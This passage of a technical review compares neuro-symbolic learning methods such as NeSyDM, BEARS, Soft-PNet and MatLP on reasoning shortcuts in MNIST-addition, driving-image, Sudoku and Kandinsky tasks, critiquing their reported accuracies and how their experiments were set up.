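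How NeSyDM turns samples into an answer matters as much as the choice of method. Voting on each digit separately and adding the winners, instead of voting on the sum, raises the unconditional model's OOD label accuracy on MNAdd-Half from 11.0% to 44.1% with the same trained network. It also lowers ordinary accuracy from 99.1% to 79.4%, because the winning digits may come from different concept maps and no longer add up to the right sum.

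For real driving images, both BEARS and NeSyDM report only ordinary test scores on BDD-OIA, so their claims there rest on annotated concepts and calibration. van Krieken and colleagues found bugs in the code that computed the earlier scores and recalculated them:

| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 63.7% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| BEARS | 60.8% | 19.3% | 16.0% |
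| NeSyDM, unconditional | 61.7% | 18.5% | 18.9% |

The BEARS paper reported a concept F1 of 34% for DeepProbLog. The newer methods, BEARS and NeSyDM, are both better calibrated than DeepProbLog, but neither recognises the concepts well, and NeSyDM recognises them no better than BEARS.

### Prototypes: one labelled image per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia proposed prototype-based grounding for neuro-symbolic models in 2025. Their method gives the network a few labelled images of each concept and averages their positions in the network's internal space to form a prototype. The network then classifies a new image by its distance to each prototype. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, one labelled example per concept removes as many definite shortcuts as full concept supervision if the concepts form separate clusters. The overview also reports that prototypes did not remove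 all shortcuts on BDD-OIA.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) combines prototypes with soft grounding, an earlier method that searches among the concept combinations that fit each label. For example, if the label is 10, soft grounding keeps one candidate pair of digits, proposes other pairs with the same sum, and tends to move to those to which the network assigns a higher probability. Early in training, the network cannot yet recognize digits, so its probabilities can lead the search to a shortcut. The new method, Soft-PNet, keeps 20 candidates and ranks them by how closely the images resemble the prototypes.

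The researchers trained on the 16 pairs of MNAdd-EvenOdd and tested on pairs of one even and one odd digit. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Method | OOD concepts | OOD labels |
|---|---|---|
| Soft grounding | 27.3% ± 11.5 | 5.1% ± 4.7 |
| Prototypes with the semantic loss | 85.4% ± 17.2 | 73.8% ± 29.8 |
| Soft-PNet | 96.4% ± 6.3 | 93.0% ± 12.2 |

These are by far the highest OOD scores in this group of papers. They are also consistent with a model that occasionally misreads a digit. If it reads 96.4% of digits correctly and its errors are independent, it should get 93% of the sums right. The evidence that Soft-PNet beats the older prototype method is weaker. Scores vary widely between runs and each method had only ten, so the 19-point gap in label accuracy is just under twice its standard error.

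Galván-López and colleagues attribute soft grounding's failure to a shortcut, but the paper gives no ordinary test scores for this task, so training may simply have failed. Always answering 9 would score 20% on these pairs, four times soft grounding's score.

On its other two tasks, Visual Sudoku and a Kandinsky task, the paper has no OOD split. Its claims there rest on agreement with concept annotations:

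| Task | Method | Concepts | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Sudoku | Prototypes with the semantic loss | 98.8% | 91.2% |
| Visual Sudoku | Soft-PNet | 98.6% | 89.8% |
| Kandinsky | Prototypes with the semantic loss | 91.5% | 83.8% |
| Kandinsky | Soft-PNet | 90.3% | 81.6% |

The Sudoku results suggest that the labelled images contribute a lot. When prototypes were no longer used to rank candidates, digit accuracy fell only to 90.0%. Sudoku rules do not determine which symbol is which digit, so the model must have learned this from the labelled images, which were still used elsewhere in training. The experiments do not include a network trained on those images alone, so they do not show how much the rules add.

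### Matrix-based logic programming

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, propose to prevent shortcuts by changing how the rules give feedback to the network. Their method, MatLP, writes the rules as matrices and computes

h = min(1, D(1 − min(1, Q(1 − w)))).

Here w lists the truth values of all statements and their negations, each row of Q marks the conditions of one rule, and D links the rules to their conclusions. If a rule has two conditions with truth values of 0.9 and 0.8, the shortfalls of 0.1 and 0.2 add up to 0.3, so the rule holds to degree 0.7. Each statement, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3", has its own entry in w, so when a rule is broken, the correction goes directly to the outputs responsible.

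The main experiments report no label accuracy for MNAdd-Half and no OOD split. The claim is based on accuracy for single digits from 0 to 4 as the researchers add sums to the training set. NeurASP, included for comparison, couples a neural network to an answer set programming solver.

| Training sums | DeepProbLog | Logic Tensor Network | NeurASP | MatLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 0.2% | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
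| Also 0 + 2 | 0.2% | 19.1% | 97.4% | 68.3% |
| Also 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 0.2% | 19.1% | 91.7% | 80.1% |
| Also 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 0.2% | 19.1% | 99.4% | 81.8% |
| Also 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 | 0.2% | 19.1% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

Only the original four sums allow shortcuts, and there MatLP did not avoid them. Both shortcuts read 0 and 1 correctly and the other three digits wrongly. Zeros and ones make up about 41% of the MNIST test images of these five digits, so a model that learns either shortcut scores 41.1%. Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 determines the reading of 2, which then determines the readings of 3 and 4. From the second row on, the table therefore shows how well each method trains on a task without shortcuts.

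The rules in the paper are also stricter than addition. For a sum of 5, they accept only a 2 followed by a 3, so the sum identifies both digits. If the experiments used the rules as printed, the labels amounted to concept supervision, and the score of 41.1% came from failed training rather than a shortcut.

DeepProbLog's score of 0.2% more likely reflects failed training or an error in the set-up, so it isn't evidence of a shortcut either. A model that gets 0 + 0 = 0 right has to read zeros correctly, and that alone would give it a score of about 19%. In the tests by van Krieken and colleagues, DeepProbLog got 98.2% of the ordinary sums and 42.8% of the digits right.

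The evidence for MatLP is stronger on a different fault, in which a model satisfies a rule by ensuring that it never applies. Takemura and Inoue replaced all labels for the digit 6 with a rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. DeepProbLog, NeurASP and the semantic loss never recognised a 6. They rarely broke the rule, because they avoided classifying the rotated images as 9s. MatLP recognised 92.3% of the 6s, and DeepStochLog, an older grammar-based system, recognised 97.7%.

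### Do better concepts bring better OOD labels?

On MNAdd-Half, the four models in the NeSyDM table rank in the same order on OOD concepts and OOD labels, and so do the three methods in the Soft-PNet table. But on MNAdd-EvenOdd, conditional NeSyDM predicts OOD concepts best in its group and gets almost no labels right.

A method can improve concepts considerably before OOD label accuracy shows it, partly because a sum needs two correct digits. If errors are independent, a model with 62% concept accuracy gets both digits right in about 38% of sums, and one with 14% does so in only about 2%. At low concept accuracy, the way errors combine affects the labels more than the number of errors does, because two wrong digits can cancel out or voting can produce a wrong sum.

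Concept accuracy on familiar pairs is a less reliable guide to OOD performance. On MNAdd-Half, unconditional NeSyDM scores 8 points higher than the conditional version in concept accuracy on familiar pairs, but 17 points lower in label accuracy on OOD pairs.

### Why the scores do not give a ranking

Soft-PNet's 93.0% and NeSyDM's 0.0% both come from models trained on the even-and-odd sums, but the experiments differ in several ways. Only Soft-PNet had labelled digits, ten in all. It was tested only on mixed pairs, while NeSyDM's test also included unseen pairs of two even or two odd digits. Soft-PNet also classifies each digit from its own image alone, so it avoids the dependence between digits that probably hurt NeSyDM. Even within the Soft-PNet paper, the soft-grounding baseline used a different image network from the prototype methods.

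The researchers also chose their settings differently. For BEARS, Marconato and colleagues chose settings that gave low label error and high disagreement within the ensemble on validation data. van Krieken and colleagues tried about 30 settings on validation data, then adjusted the weight of the entropy term to balance accuracy and calibration. Concept ECE is the only calibration measure they report, so this adjustment may have used concept annotations, which would give NeSyDM a little indirect concept supervision. They tuned the conditional version and reused its settings for the unconditional one, which may have put the latter at a disadvantage.

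Choosing settings by ordinary label accuracy is not a reliable way to get better concepts. The two versions of NeSyDM both score 99.1% on ordinary MNAdd-Half labels, yet one gets 10.9% of the OOD labels right and the other 28.3%. The comparison of DER with COOL had the same problem. A tester could choose settings with a validation set of separating items, but the final test would then need items that expose other shortcuts, as it does after training on a second task.
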